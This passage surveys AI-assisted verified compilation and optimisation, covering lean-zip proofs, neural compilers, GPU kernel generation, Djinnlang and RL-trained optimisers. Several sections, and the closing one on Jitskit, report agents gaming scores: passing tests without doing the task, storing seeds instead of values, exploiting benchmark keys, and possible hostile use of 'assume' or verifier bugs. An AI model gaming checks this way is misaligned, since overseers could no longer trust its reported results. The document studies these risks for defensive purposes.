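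The same post describes a decoder for Zstandard, a compression format, written in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Language models took about 20 minutes to prove four properties of its decoding tables, such as that every entry leads to a valid next entry. The proofs cover every table the code can build, while the standard provides only three sample tables for testing. Those samples are still useful because a program could satisfy all four properties but put the symbols in the wrong order and decode ordinary files incorrectly.

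lean-zip, the project that inspired this decoder, also includes a compressor. de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes how a general-purpose AI converted zlib, a very common compression library, from C to Lean, got it through the test suite and then proved a round-trip theorem:

```
for all data smaller than 1,073,741,824 bytes, at every level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = ok data
```

The compression level controls how much computation the program uses to make its output smaller. Researchers had worked toward this kind of result by hand, as in Carlsson and Rönning's *A Deflate-like compressor in HOL* (2022).

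The theorem covers far more data than anyone could test, but only data compressed by lean-zip itself. It does not cover files from other compressors, damaged files or files written by attackers. It would also hold if `compress` and `decompress` both returned their input unchanged. lean-zip has further proofs about parts of the format, and its test suite provides some evidence that it can read files made by other programs.

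kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it in April 2026. The blogger removed the theorems and documentation, so that nothing would tell a Claude agent that the code was verified, and asked the agent to find bugs. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, with 105,823,818 executions in total. They found no illegal memory accesses in lean-zip's own code, but they did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs cover.

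One bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, a part of lean-zip that nobody had proved anything about. An archive's header gives the size of each compressed file, and lean-zip tried to read that many bytes without checking the number against the archive's actual size. A 156-byte archive whose header gave a size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that manages memory for every compiled Lean program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, and the sum wraps around at 2<sup>64</sup>. If a header gives the size as 2<sup>64</sup> − 1, the runtime reserves 23 bytes and then lets the program read far more data into that space. Every Lean proof about a running program depends on the assumption that the runtime is correct, so no theorem about lean-zip could have revealed this bug.

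Both bugs started from the same unchecked number. If lean-zip had compared that number with the size of the archive, neither crafted file would have worked against lean-zip, but other Lean programs would still have been exposed to the runtime bug.

The 105 million runs are good evidence of memory safety but weaker evidence for the theorem, since a decompressor could return the wrong bytes without crashing.

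### Making the code faster without losing the proof

*Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes how having a proof let agents rewrite lean-zip aggressively and repeatedly. Lean rechecked the proof after every change, and if a change broke it, the agents had to repair the proof or abandon the change. In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77 seconds. Some highly optimised libraries were still faster, and lean-zip used more memory.

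Tests are a much weaker safeguard, because an agent rewarded for speed can learn to pass them without doing the task correctly. *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (Ye, Ghai and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found correctness failures in 39.5% of the graphics-chip programs that an optimisation system had accepted after testing.

A proof prevents cheating only on what its theorem covers, though. The fastest way to satisfy the round-trip theorem is to leave the data uncompressed, so anyone who lets agents optimise a compressor against this theorem also has to measure the size of the output.

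Ye and colleagues avoid this problem by proving a stricter theorem, that the new function returns exactly what the old one does for every input, so the old code serves as the specification. They had agents translate 17 existing applications into Lean and optimise them, which produced 92 proved rewrites. The rewrites sped up 47 of 51 realistic uses of the applications, and the average speedup across all 51 was 12%. The proofs don't cover the translation into Lean, which Ye and colleagues could only check by testing against the original programs. The optimised versions were also generally still slower than those originals.

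### When nobody agrees on the grammar

Proving that a parser accepts the right inputs requires an exact definition of those inputs, and standards are often too vague to provide one. The prose that defines VXLAN, a networking format, doesn't give the order of some header bits, so readers have to work it out from a diagram. The standard for RTP, which carries audio and video, gives its version number as two but doesn't clearly require receivers to reject other numbers. 3DGen consistently made two a requirement, while Wireshark accepts other versions. Even the C99 grammar allowed two readings of `int f(int (a));` when `a` names a type, until a later correction resolved the ambiguity.

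Anyone who formalises a vague standard has to choose how to interpret it, and no proof can confirm that choice. Senjak (2018) faced this problem with Deflate, the compression format that lean-zip implements. Senjak found the standard hard to read, wrote a mathematical version of it, and tested that version on a well-known collection of files because there was nothing to prove it against.

Sometimes the standard is clear but real data doesn't follow it. The standard for GRE, which wraps one kind of network packet inside another, requires version number zero, but a variant in use sets it to one. A parser that is provably sound for the standard has to reject the variant's packets, even if customers want them accepted.

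Ramananandro argues that receivers should be strict, contrary to Postel's principle, an old rule of internet engineering that recommends being liberal in what one accepts. Strictness makes sense for Hyper-V, where a malformed packet may be an attack, but not for HTML, whose standard prescribes a tree even for broken pages. To prove an HTML parser correct, someone would have to formalise all of the standard's rules for repairing broken pages and then show that the parser always returns the prescribed tree.

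When an old program is the only authority on a format, a new parser proven to behave identically would still have the old bugs. Fakhoury and colleagues warn against blindly copying old tools, and suggest using 3DGen's solver to compare possible descriptions of the format. For any two descriptions, the solver can usually either show that they accept the same packets or produce a packet that only one of them accepts. For eight protocols, 3DGen had several descriptions that passed every test, and for seven of those protocols at least two descriptions differed. One description of ARP, a protocol for finding devices on a local network, allowed any amount of extra data after the header. A person still has to decide which description is right, but judging one packet is much easier than auditing a whole description.

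Memory safety and termination don't depend on that decision. Developers can prove both while they are still arguing about which inputs are valid.

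## Language models used as the translator

A language model can do a compiler's whole job, reading source code or IR as its prompt and writing assembly one token at a time, choosing each token based on its probability given the text so far. Researchers call this neural compilation. The model isn't required to track which register holds which value, as a conventional code generator does, so it can write valid assembly that behaves differently from the input program.

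The compiled version of `share`, for example, moved `n` out of register `edx` before dividing. Suppose a model forgets that instruction:

```
lea  eax, [rdi+rsi]    a + b
cdq                    widen the sum to 64 bits, overwriting edx
idiv edx               divide by whatever edx now holds
ret
```

The assembler accepts this, but `cdq` fills `edx` with copies of the sum's sign bit. If the sum is zero or more, the program divides by zero and crashes. If the sum is −6, `edx` holds −1 and the function returns 6, whatever `n` was.

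### Early accuracy figures

Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle (2021), in *Learning C to x86 Translation*, trained networks on up to 500,000 C functions paired with GCC's assembly for them. Training maximised

```
Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)
```

where xᵢ is a C function, yᵢ is GCC's assembly for it and θ stands for the network's weights. This rewards copying GCC's text, and a wrong register is only one wrong token among many. On 64 test functions, the best network's output scored 78 out of 100 for overlap with GCC's text, but only 21 functions gave the right results. On a different test set, 98.5% of the smallest network's output was valid assembly, but it had nothing to do with the C code in the prompt.

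*Meta Large Language Model Compiler* (Cummins, Seeker and colleagues, 2024) presents LLM Compiler, a model trained on 546 billion tokens, mostly IR and assembly. Part of its training was to predict the code LLVM would produce by applying a given list of passes. At its best, 95.6% of its output compiled and 20% matched LLVM's exactly. Code that differs from LLVM's can still be correct, so 20% is a lower bound on the share of correct output. In practice, Cummins and colleagues took only a suggested list of passes from the model and had LLVM apply it to produce the code.

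General-purpose models have since overtaken both systems, although progress was slow at first. In *Exploring the Feasibility of End-to-End Large Language Model as a Compiler*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to compile 20 short C routines. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, succeeded 28% of the time on x86 and 35% on ARM. The tools caught most of the errors, such as non-existent instructions. Together, the four models produced over 16,000 compilation errors and only 622 wrong results, though one bad program can cause many compilation errors. The wrong results are more serious because they are miscompilations.

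Fang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *QiMeng-NeuComBack*, had a model debug its own failed translations from LLVM IR and add the lessons to its prompt. This raised its success rate on x86 from 44% to 64%. Of the 16 programs it got right, 14 ran faster than Clang's `-O3` output. Fang and colleagues also had to make the tests stricter, because the original benchmark filled its arrays with constants, so a loop that read the wrong element still got the right answer.

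These models are now well behind the best, but even a much better one has to get thousands of functions right.

### How errors add up

Translators usually split a large project into functions, translate each one and put the results back together, as the survey by Zhang and colleagues describes. If each function comes out right with probability p, and the errors are independent, then all n functions are right with probability pⁿ. For a program of 1,000 functions:

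```
0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37        37%
0.99¹⁰⁰⁰  ≈ 0.00004     0.004%
```

For a 99% chance that the whole program is right, the model could make only about one error in 100,000 functions.

Translation errors probably aren't independent. A model that misunderstands one language feature will get many functions wrong in programs that use it and few elsewhere. At 99.9% accuracy per function, a program of 1,000 functions has one wrong function on average. If errors are independent, the program has a 37% chance of being flawless. If they come in groups of ten, there is only one group per ten programs on average, so the chance rises to about 90%, but each program with errors has at least ten wrong functions.

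A checker changes the arithmetic more. Suppose the model retries each function until the checker accepts it, and the checker accepts every correct translation but also a fraction m of the wrong ones. The share of accepted translations that are wrong is then

```
(1 − p)·m / (p + (1 − p)·m)
```

if the attempts are independent. These are the chances that all 1,000 functions are right:

| Right on one attempt | No checker | Checker misses 1% of wrong translations | Perfect checker |
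|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 37% | 99% | 100% |
| 99% | 0.004% | 90% | 100% |
| 64% | practically 0 | 0.4% | 100% |

If the checker is perfect, a less accurate model only slows translation down, because wrong outputs are rejected and retried. A model that translates a function correctly 64% of the time needs only 1.6 attempts per function on average. If the checker accepts some wrong translations, as ordinary tests do, a less accurate model also leads to more errors in the accepted code. Translation validation, which tries to prove that each output refines its source, can reduce the share of wrong translations accepted to zero if the validator is sound.

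Retries also help less if the model keeps making the same mistake. Armengol-Estapé and O'Boyle found that their networks tended to fail on the same functions. If every attempt at a function is wrong, a perfect checker would reject them all, so the failure would be visible and a conventional compiler could translate the function instead.

### Replacing the Triton compiler's backend

In *AI as a Compiler*, Costa, Castes and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of retry loop on GPU code. Triton is a language for writing kernels, the functions that a GPU runs on many threads at once. Its compiler normally translates a kernel through several IRs to PTX, an assembly-like language for NVIDIA chips. Costa and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write the PTX directly from the Triton source, and NVIDIA's tools then turned it into machine code.

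The model had to keep the kernel's interface and was told the exact sizes of the data, the number of threads and the type of GPU. A correct PTX program P must be safe to run and must satisfy

```
P(x) ≈ K(x)   for every legal input x
```

where K is the Triton kernel and ≈ allows small differences in rounding. To test this, the system ran both versions on random inputs, including ones likely to cause overflow or a loss of precision. It rejected any PTX whose results strayed too far from Triton's. The model then studied measurements of the working version, planned improvements and had subagents try them out. Only versions that passed the checks and ran faster went into the next round, until the budget ran out.

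Costa and colleagues don't give a success rate for single attempts, but the loop found an accepted version of all twelve common kernels on three generations of GPU. They tuned the Triton versions first, so that the comparison would be fair. These are some of the results:

| Kernel | Speed relative to Triton |
|---|---|
| ReLU, sigmoid and two similar functions | within about 1% |
| Softmax | 1.08 to 1.29 |
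| Convolution | 1.17 to 2.23 |
| 16-bit matrix multiplication | 0.83 on the H100 GPU, about 1.00 on the other two |
| 8-bit matrix multiplication | 1.61 on the H100, 1.15 on the L40S, about 1.00 on the B200 |

On ten kernels from recent machine-learning papers, the model's code ran at 0.97 to 3.34 times the speed of Triton's. The biggest gain was on BitDelta, which stores each weight as one bit representing +1 or −1. Triton's version unpacks the bit, calculates the number and converts it to 16-bit floating point. In that format, +1 and −1 differ only in the sign bit. The model's version therefore skips the arithmetic and puts the stored bit straight into the sign position, which no pass in Triton's compiler does.

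Only the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, matched Triton's speed on 16-bit matrix multiplication, at 1.00 times. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 0.97 times Triton's speed and GPT-5.4 reached 0.73. GPT-5.6 Luna never produced an acceptable kernel.

GPT-6 Astra may have seen many of these kernels in training, so Costa and colleagues also gave it random integer programs of about 150 lines that computed nothing recognisable. It translated all of them correctly. It also followed the code in a kernel that was named ReLU and implemented ReLU but had comments specifying a different function, GELU.

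Generating a simple kernel usually costs less than $1.50 in model fees, and a convolution or matrix multiplication kernel costs roughly $5 to $12. Triton compiles a kernel in milliseconds, so the fee makes sense only for heavily used kernels. Five runs on FlashAttention, a common attention kernel, with a budget of $15 each, gave an average speed of 1.24 times Triton's, which cuts the running time by 19%. If a GPU costs $3 an hour, the new kernel recovers a $15 fee after replacing about 26 hours of the old one's work. However, five identical searches for a faster convolution gave speedups ranging from 1.71 to 2.23 times, and most published figures come from a single run.

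Costa and colleagues also tried requiring a proof that the model's PTX program computes the same thing as the reference. They used an existing tool, Volta, but it didn't support many of the instructions that make recent GPUs fast. When programs had to pass Volta as well as the tests, the model's best matrix multiplication on the B200 fell from 1.03 times Triton's speed to 0.24, and FlashAttention fell from 1.37 to 0.78.

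Costa and colleagues then extended Volta, which could now verify ten of the twelve common kernels and six of the ten recent ones without slowing them down. But the extension added 18,000 lines to the code that must be correct, and they don't claim the extension is sound. Volta also treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so numerical tests are still needed to catch bad rounding.

### Djinnlang: a model inside a conventional toolchain

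Triton code already spells out the computation, so the old compiler can supply the right answers. Henniger, Chong and Amin (2026), in *Djinnlang*, start from programs that only describe the answer. A function that finds the smallest number in a list can look like this in their language:

```
func smallest(items: seq<int>) -> m: int
requires |items| > 0:
    m in items
    for y in items:
        m <= y
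```

It means that `m` is in the list and that nothing in the list is smaller. The `for` line means "for every y", though it looks like a loop. A conventional translator turns this into a specification for Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and leaves blanks for the code and the proofs. A coding agent fills in the blanks, retrying until the verifier accepts the result. Dafny's ordinary compiler then produces the executable.

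A proof that the code meets its specification isn't enough if the specification is loose. Without the last two lines, `smallest` could return any element of the list. Djinnlang therefore also requires a proof that the specification allows only one answer:

```
q(x, o₁) and q(x, o₂)  ⟹  o₁ = o₂
```

Here q(x, o) means that output o satisfies all the constraints for the valid input x. The agent must also prove that such an output exists for every valid input. The lean-zip round-trip theorem would fail as a Djinnlang specification, because many different compressors satisfy it.

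The agent could also try to cheat by using Dafny's `assume` statement, which makes the verifier accept a claim without proof. Before each final check, Djinnlang's tool regenerates the specification from the programmer's source, confirms that the agent hasn't changed what it had to prove, and rejects any solution that contains `assume` or similar shortcuts.

Two models compiled three test programs: a Sudoku solver, a data compressor and an interpreter for a small language. Both completed all 256 proof obligations, but in very different styles:

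| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Total compile time | 21 hours | 33 minutes |
| Estimated cost | $1,026 | $47 |
| Solving the hard Sudoku puzzles | 0.13 s | 47.8 s |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | 0.63 s | 25.6 s |
| Running a billion interpreter steps | 18.5 s | 189 s |

The running times were measured after a round of optimisation. Both models' programs are provably correct, but the specification doesn't cover speed, so a user who recompiles with another model may get a program hundreds of times slower. Henniger and colleagues suggest using GPT-6 Astra as a kind of debug mode. They also note that a hostile model could deliberately write code that runs slowly on certain inputs, or exploit a bug in the verifier.

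Djinnlang can compile its own translator, which has 4,088 lines of specification and 2,106 proof obligations. GPT-6 Astra completed the obligations over several days for an estimated $1,950. While Henniger and colleagues were still drafting the specification, four obligations could not be proved because the draft was wrong. A model that only wrote plausible code might have implemented those mistakes.

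### Whether anyone still needs a compiler

Costa and colleagues suggest that AI compilers could eventually replace hand-written IRs. Sul and Ré (2026), in *Retire the Abstractions*, expect specialised GPU languages to be replaced first, including their own, ThunderKittens. In 2025 they built a layer of abstraction for writing a "megakernel", which packs many steps of a model's computation into one GPU program. In 2026 they used coding agents to write another without the layer. But they still had to tell the agents a good deal about the design, and they kept their reference implementations and tests. They say a layer can be removed only if there is still an oracle, a trusted way to check the code, once the layer is gone. They also warn that ten teams with ten custom megakernels would have ten separate sets of bugs, whereas teams that share a language test the same code.

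Bleecher Snyder (2026), in *Claude Is Not a Compiler*, considers comparing Claude to a compiler a category error. A compiler makes decisions at one level, from source code to binary, while an agent can work across all levels. Bleecher Snyder thinks this makes an agent better than a compiler.

Klaiber (2026), in *LLMs Will Not Replace AI Compilers. They Will Call Them*, objects mainly to the amount of computation required. A model performs billions of arithmetic operations per token to reach decisions that a purpose-built algorithm makes in milliseconds. Klaiber expects models to call compiler passes, just as they call a program to encode video instead of encoding it token by token, and to write parts of new compilers. This argument is convincing for most code, which people compile often and which takes little computation to run. It is much weaker for the kernels that Costa and colleagues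 have in mind, which run on thousands of GPUs for months.

The developers of TVM, an open-source compiler for machine-learning models, have a different reason for keeping compilers. In a November 2026 post that Barber (2026) quotes in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, they accept that agents can handle the low-level details. But agents search by trial and error, which costs money, and somebody has to check what they find. Projects that each invent their own intermediate representation (IR) and tools repeat that work. The TVM developers want a small, stable foundation with a shared IR, which they have formalised in Lean, and checkers for mistakes in memory access and synchronisation. Agents could then choose their own optimisations on top of it. Eventually, they write, "we may no longer need a compiler that actually compiles anything", but the tools for understanding and verifying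 programs would remain.

The strongest evidence against a shared IR comes from Together Compiler, another system that Barber describes. Its agents spent about 20% of their time reading the source code of the system they were speeding up. An IR should have saved them that effort, but they found better optimisations with the full source, because even an extended IR couldn't express some of them. This is a problem for an IR as the agents' working language, but it matters less for checking. Costa and colleagues' system no longer uses Triton, the old compiler, to translate kernels, but it still depends on Triton for checking, because they tested every kernel against Triton's results. On a new chip with no compiler, engineers could still compare results with those from the same kernel running on an NVIDIA GPU.

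Existing compilers are already changing to suit agents. Triton used to turn a multiplication followed by an addition into one fused instruction, which skips a rounding step and can change the result. According to Barber, who works at Meta, OpenAI removed the pass that did this and had its Codex agent write the fused instruction explicitly into the kernels that relied on it. The compiler became more predictable, so an agent can make a small edit without triggering an unrelated optimisation. But OpenAI had updated only its own kernels. When it announced the change at a Triton conference, the new version was already public, and some people in the audience hurriedly began searching their own code.

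## Reinforcement learning and search for faster code

GPT-6 Astra found its fast GPU kernels by trial and error, but its weights didn't change. In reinforcement learning (RL), the result of each attempt also changes the model, so later attempts tend to be better. To treat optimisation as an RL problem, researchers define a state, a set of actions and a reward. The state is the current program. An action changes it, for example by running a pass, inlining a function or rewriting some instructions. The reward measures how much faster or smaller the program becomes. The model's way of choosing actions is called its policy, and training adjusts it to collect more reward.

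When a model only picks from a compiler's existing, sound transformations, a bad choice can at worst make the code slower. A model that writes code itself can also introduce errors, so its reward has to depend on correctness as well as speed.

### Learning when to inline

Inlining replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. This saves the call and often lets later passes simplify the copy. It usually makes the program larger, but if the function has no other callers, the compiler can delete the original. LLVM uses heuristics, rules of thumb that engineers have tuned for years, to decide which calls to inline. *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021) replaced those rules with a small neural network when compiling programs that need to be as small as possible.

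At each call the network chooses 1 (inline) or 0 (don't). Not inlining earns nothing, and inlining earns

```
size(caller before) − size(caller after) + size(callee, if deleted)
```

Suppose a 40-byte function has one caller, which grows from 200 to 225 bytes when the compiler inlines the function. The compiler can then delete the function, so the reward is −25 + 40 = 15 bytes. If the function has another caller, the compiler has to keep it, and the reward for the same decision is −25 bytes.

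LLVM doesn't know these sizes when it decides, because it inlines at the IR stage and generates machine code much later. Trofin and colleagues therefore used only R, the total reduction for each finished module (a unit of code that LLVM compiles in one go). In simplified form, after compiling n modules they updated the network's weights θ by

```
θ ← θ + α · (1/n) Σᵢ (Rᵢ − Bᵢ) Σₜ ∇ log π(aᵢₜ | sᵢₜ)
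```

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network chooses action a in state s, α sets the step size, and B is the reduction that LLVM's own heuristic achieves. The update makes all the network's decisions on a module more likely if it beats the heuristic there, and less likely if it does worse. Good and bad decisions in the same module get the same credit, so this method needs more data than one that scores each decision.

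The network took 11 numbers as input, such as how many callers the function has and how many arguments are constants. Trofin and colleagues first trained it to imitate LLVM's heuristic, then trained it further on a Google search application with more than 28,000 modules. After 12 hours, the application's code was 4.95% smaller with the network than with `-Oz`, LLVM's setting for optimising size. A larger network, trained by trying random changes to its weights, reached 5.94% but needed far more computation. The finished network stays fixed while the compiler is in use and adds about 1% to compile time.

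Trofin and colleagues' rule was to "replace heuristics, not semantics-preserving code". LLVM still checks whether it may inline a call and does the inlining itself, so a bad policy can at worst make the code larger or slower. A fixed limit on growth keeps the code from becoming too large for the later passes to handle.

### Pass orders and evolved heuristics

A model can also choose the order of the passes. If a compiler has 100 passes, there are 10<sup>40</sup> sequences of 20, so no one can try them all. *Compiler-R1* (2025) uses RL to train a language model to choose these sequences. The resulting code has on average 8.46% fewer IR instructions than code compiled with `-Oz`, though code with fewer instructions doesn't always run faster. *Reasoning Compiler* (2025) uses a language model without changing its weights. The model proposes transformations for a tree search, which mostly explores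 the branches that have done best so far.

Running time is harder to use as a reward than code size, because measurements are noisy and processors behave in complicated ways. *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives its agents evidence from inside the compiler as well as from running the program.

A language model can also write the heuristic itself. *Magellan* (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini models to write LLVM's inlining rules in C++. The model writes the logic, and a conventional tuning program sets constants such as thresholds. The system rebuilds LLVM with the new rules, compiles a large application and measures the result. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, then selects promising versions for the model to change further. Over 65% of the candidates were invalid when the model also set the constants, compared with 13% when the tuner set them.

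Magellan searched for a day and a half and found an inlining heuristic that beat LLVM's by 5.23% at reducing code size. It has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 in LLVM's handwritten version, although LLVM's version also has to serve other goals. People can read it and see why it works. For example, it readily inlines functions that have only one caller, because the compiler can then delete the original. On more than ten other Google programs it saved 8.79% on average, about the same as the 8.52% from the neural network that Google was using.

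Making code faster was much harder. Starting from a rule that never inlines anything, Gemini 2.5 Pro stopped improving at 2.4% slower than LLVM's heuristic. Gemini 3 Pro also failed to beat LLVM from the same start after about a week. It beat LLVM, by 0.61%, only when it continued from the older model's best attempt. That gain is for Clang, the program the search used to measure its progress, so it may not carry over to other programs.

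LLVM checks that inlining is legal before it calls the new heuristic, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the compiler's output is always correct. Their conclusion assumes the heuristic only reads the program. But the heuristic is ordinary C++ inside the compiler, and the interfaces it uses can also modify the IR, so someone should still review the code, which is feasible at 143 lines.

### When the model writes the code

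AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, used reinforcement learning to write short sorting routines one assembly instruction at a time. Its reward depended on whether a routine sorted test inputs correctly and how fast it ran. LLVM's C++ library adopted some of the routines. Ye and colleagues list AlphaDev among the systems that check correctness with tests.

Tests can prove that a sorting routine is correct. A routine that only compares and moves its inputs treats 10, 20, 30 the same as 1, 2, 3, so only the order of the inputs matters. Three numbers can come in 13 different orders if some may be equal, and five numbers in 541. A routine of this kind that passes all 541 tests sorts any five numbers correctly. Few functions can be proved correct with so few tests. `share`, from the first section, adds and divides its inputs, so their actual values matter.

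*SuperCoder* (2025) applies RL to longer assembly programs, which average 130 lines and contain loops. Its reward combines correctness on tests with speedup. The tests cover 87.3% of the programs' branches, so a model could break the code in the others without losing reward. As Fang, Kang and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-VeriOpt*, SuperCoder passed the tests 96% of the time and produced code 1.47 times as fast as GCC's `-O3` on average. But it had GCC's optimised code in its prompt, and its accuracy fell to zero when that code was removed.

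### A reward that requires a proof

Let u be the speedup, the old running time divided by the new one. A simple reward based on tests would be

```
r = u    if the output passes every test
r = 0    otherwise
```

A program that recognises the test inputs and returns stored answers would earn a large reward. LLM-VeriOpt instead uses Alive2, a tool that tries to prove for every input that a rewritten LLVM function keeps the original's meaning. The reward in its last training stage is

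```
r = min(1, (u − 1)/(U − 1))^γ    if Alive2 verifies the output and u > 1
r = 0                            otherwise
```

A program that returns stored answers earns nothing under this rule, because it is wrong on other inputs. Returning the original code unchanged also earns nothing, because the speedup u is then 1. The exponent γ is greater than 1, which favours large speedups. The reward reaches its maximum at a speedup of U. If U were 3 and γ were 2, code that ran twice as fast would earn 0.25, and code that ran at least three times as fast would earn 1.

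LLM-VeriOpt couldn't start with this reward, because its base model was too weak. That model was Qwen-3B, a small language model with three billion parameters. The RL algorithm generates several outputs for the same function and makes the better ones more likely, so if they all earn zero it learns nothing. The earlier stages therefore used a more generous reward:

```
r = t·(1 + a·(1 + m)) + b
```

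Here t is 1 if the output has the requested format, a is 1 if Alive2 verifies it, and m is 1 if it exactly matches the output of LLVM's `instcombine`, the pass the model was learning to imitate, which replaces short groups of instructions with more efficient ones. The last term, b, measures how similar the text is to LLVM's on a scale from 0 to 1. A wrong answer in the right format scores between 1 and 2, a verified one scores at least 2, and LLVM's exact answer scores 4. The model can therefore improve gradually even while most of its output is wrong.

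Training produced four models in turn. The first, trained with this generous reward, was used mainly to collect typical mistakes and Alive2's error messages for them. The second learned from examples that pair such a mistake with its error message and the correct code. The third was trained with RL again, with extra reward for predicting Alive2's verdict on its own attempt and the reason for any rejection. The fourth was trained with the strict reward and no longer saw LLVM's answers, so it could find better ones.

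The table compares the base model with the final one on 4,386 functions that neither had trained on:

| Output | Qwen-3B | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| Changed and verified | 16.4% | 88.3% |
| Verified, but only a copy of the input | 56.8% | 1.5% |
| Valid code with the wrong meaning | 4.2% | 5.4% |
| Invalid code | 21.1% | 3.0% |
| Alive2 could not decide | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The final model still miscompiles about one function in 19, slightly more than the base model, which mostly avoided mistakes by copying its input. Training with a verifier doesn't remove the need to verify each output. LLM-VeriOpt keeps the original function whenever Alive2 doesn't accept the new one, so training only raises the number of functions the model can improve.

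The verified code was 2.30 times as fast as unoptimised code, compared with 2.39 times for `instcombine`. These figures are estimates based on the sum of LLVM's cost for each instruction, not measured running times, and unoptimised code is an easy baseline. The model beat `instcombine` on 20.1% of functions and did worse on 22.6%. Using the better version of each function gave a 17% gain over `instcombine` alone.

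Some of these wins would disappear in a full compiler. In one case, a function stored two zeros in memory and read them back, and the model reduced it to `return 0`. `instcombine` kept the memory accesses, but other LLVM passes remove them. The model was also bad at arithmetic. It left seven arithmetic instructions in a function that `instcombine` reduced to the constant −159.

Fang and colleagues also found that `instcombine` quite often produces code that Alive2 can prove wrong, and they left those cases out of the training data. So choosing only from a compiler's existing passes isn't completely safe either. Alive2 was also wrong in a couple of test cases, probably because its support for loops is limited.

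Loops also limit how many rewrites a verifier can accept. Ye and colleagues report that Alive2 accepted only 38.2% of the test programs of LLM-Vectorizer, an earlier system in which a model rewrote loops. *Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) adds runtime checks because symbolic verification alone leaves many useful rewrites unused. In *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization* (2026), a model retries with feedback when Alive2 rejects its code. The model didn't beat Wyvern, the optimiser it had learned to imitate, and verification encouraged cautious rewrites.

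### Mixing compiler passes with rewrites

Researchers usually fall back on tests when no verifier is available or when they want bolder changes. *Agentic Code Optimization via Compiler-LLM Cooperation* (Mikek, Vashchilenko and colleagues, 2026) presents ACCLAIM, in which a guiding agent has six tools. Three are the main parts of Clang and LLVM (front end, optimiser and code generator), and the other three are agents that rewrite C, IR and assembly.

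One example shows why combining the model with LLVM can help. A program counts the 1 bits in every number up to k with nested loops. The model replaced the inner loop with a built-in bit-counting operation, which LLVM hadn't done. LLVM then changed the remaining loop to handle several numbers at once.

On a sample of 100 programs from coding contests, ACCLAIM's code had a geometric mean speedup of 1.25 over Clang's `-O3` output and a median speedup of 1.10. One program became 1,384 times faster, partly because the model replaced repeated memory allocations with two. Without that program, the mean would be about 1.16. An agent that only rewrote the C source had a mean speedup of 1.18 and a median of 1.12, so most of the benefit seems to come from changing the source.

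Only about half of the models' rewrites passed the tests, so the quality of the tests matters. Another agent writes a script that generates 15 inputs, and ACCLAIM compares the new program's output with the original's. It can try up to 72 rewrites on the same inputs and keeps the fastest that passes. Choosing the fastest favours programs that skip work the tests don't check. Mikek and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models would make fewer mistakes, but passing on 15 inputs would still be weak evidence that a rewrite is correct.

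### A thousand agents writing GPU kernels

Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*, ran a much larger search, with over a thousand agents at once. They used SOL-ExecBench, an NVIDIA benchmark of 235 GPU problems taken from real AI models. The model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't change during the search. Progress accumulated in an archive of every correct kernel for each problem. A controlling agent reads the archive, picks a kernel to start from and gives another agent one idea to try. The reward for a correct kernel k is its average speedup over the input sizes W:

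```
R(k) = ( ∏ over w in W of  t_base(w) / t_k(w) )^(1/|W|)
```

Here t<sub>base</sub> is the running time of the benchmark's PyTorch version.

The archive also keeps slow kernels, which can lead to better ones. On one problem, the search had reached a speedup of 9.71 when the controller started a redesign of one part. The first attempt reached only 1.52 and the next 7.10, so a search that kept only improvements would have discarded the new design. A third agent combined the new part with the best kernel so far and reached 13.97, and descendants of that kernel reached 27.36.

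By 11 November 2026, the kernels averaged 4.40 times the speed of the baseline on 209 problems and ranked first on all three public leaderboards that Qu and colleagues entered. The number of attempts mattered more than how cleverly they were chosen. The controlling agent beat a fixed search formula on 35 of 38 problems when both had the same amount of time, but on only 15 when both had the same number of attempts.

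The kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines, too long for people to review at the rate the agents write them. Qu and colleagues therefore built checks that the agents don't control. Besides the benchmark's own tests, these checks try other input sizes and extreme values and look for memory errors. One kernel passed all the benchmark's tests at 5.73 times the baseline speed, but its rounding errors grew too large on other input sizes. Fixing it cut the speedup to 4.17 times, but the search continued from the corrected version and eventually reached 15.20 times.

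Qu and colleagues say that they tested their kernels but did not prove them correct. Before starting, they looked for formal verification tools but found none that modelled the newest GPU instructions, which run asynchronously. The best candidate covered about 16% of the problems. Costa and colleagues had the same problem with Nvidia's Volta GPUs.

### When the score becomes the goal

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that raised its score without doing the job. The system, Jitskit, writes key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it later. Liu and colleagues chose this task partly because correctness seemed easy to check, since a read must return whatever the program last wrote under that key.

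After about 12 rounds without progress, one database became about six times faster. A surprised reviewer looked at the code and found a random-number generator in the part that reads data. The benchmark computes each value from its key and a small seed. The agent had noticed this, so its database stored only a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value, and recomputed the value on every read. The answers were still right, and every test passed.

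The saving can be large. One of Liu and colleagues' example specifications has a memory budget of 8 GB and 250 million values of 100 bytes each, which total 25 GB. The seeds would take only 4 GB.

In another run, the benchmark's keys happened to be whole numbers with few gaps. The agent used each key directly as a position in an array, with no way to handle two keys that mapped to the same position. This was fast on the benchmark but would have silently returned wrong data with most real keys.

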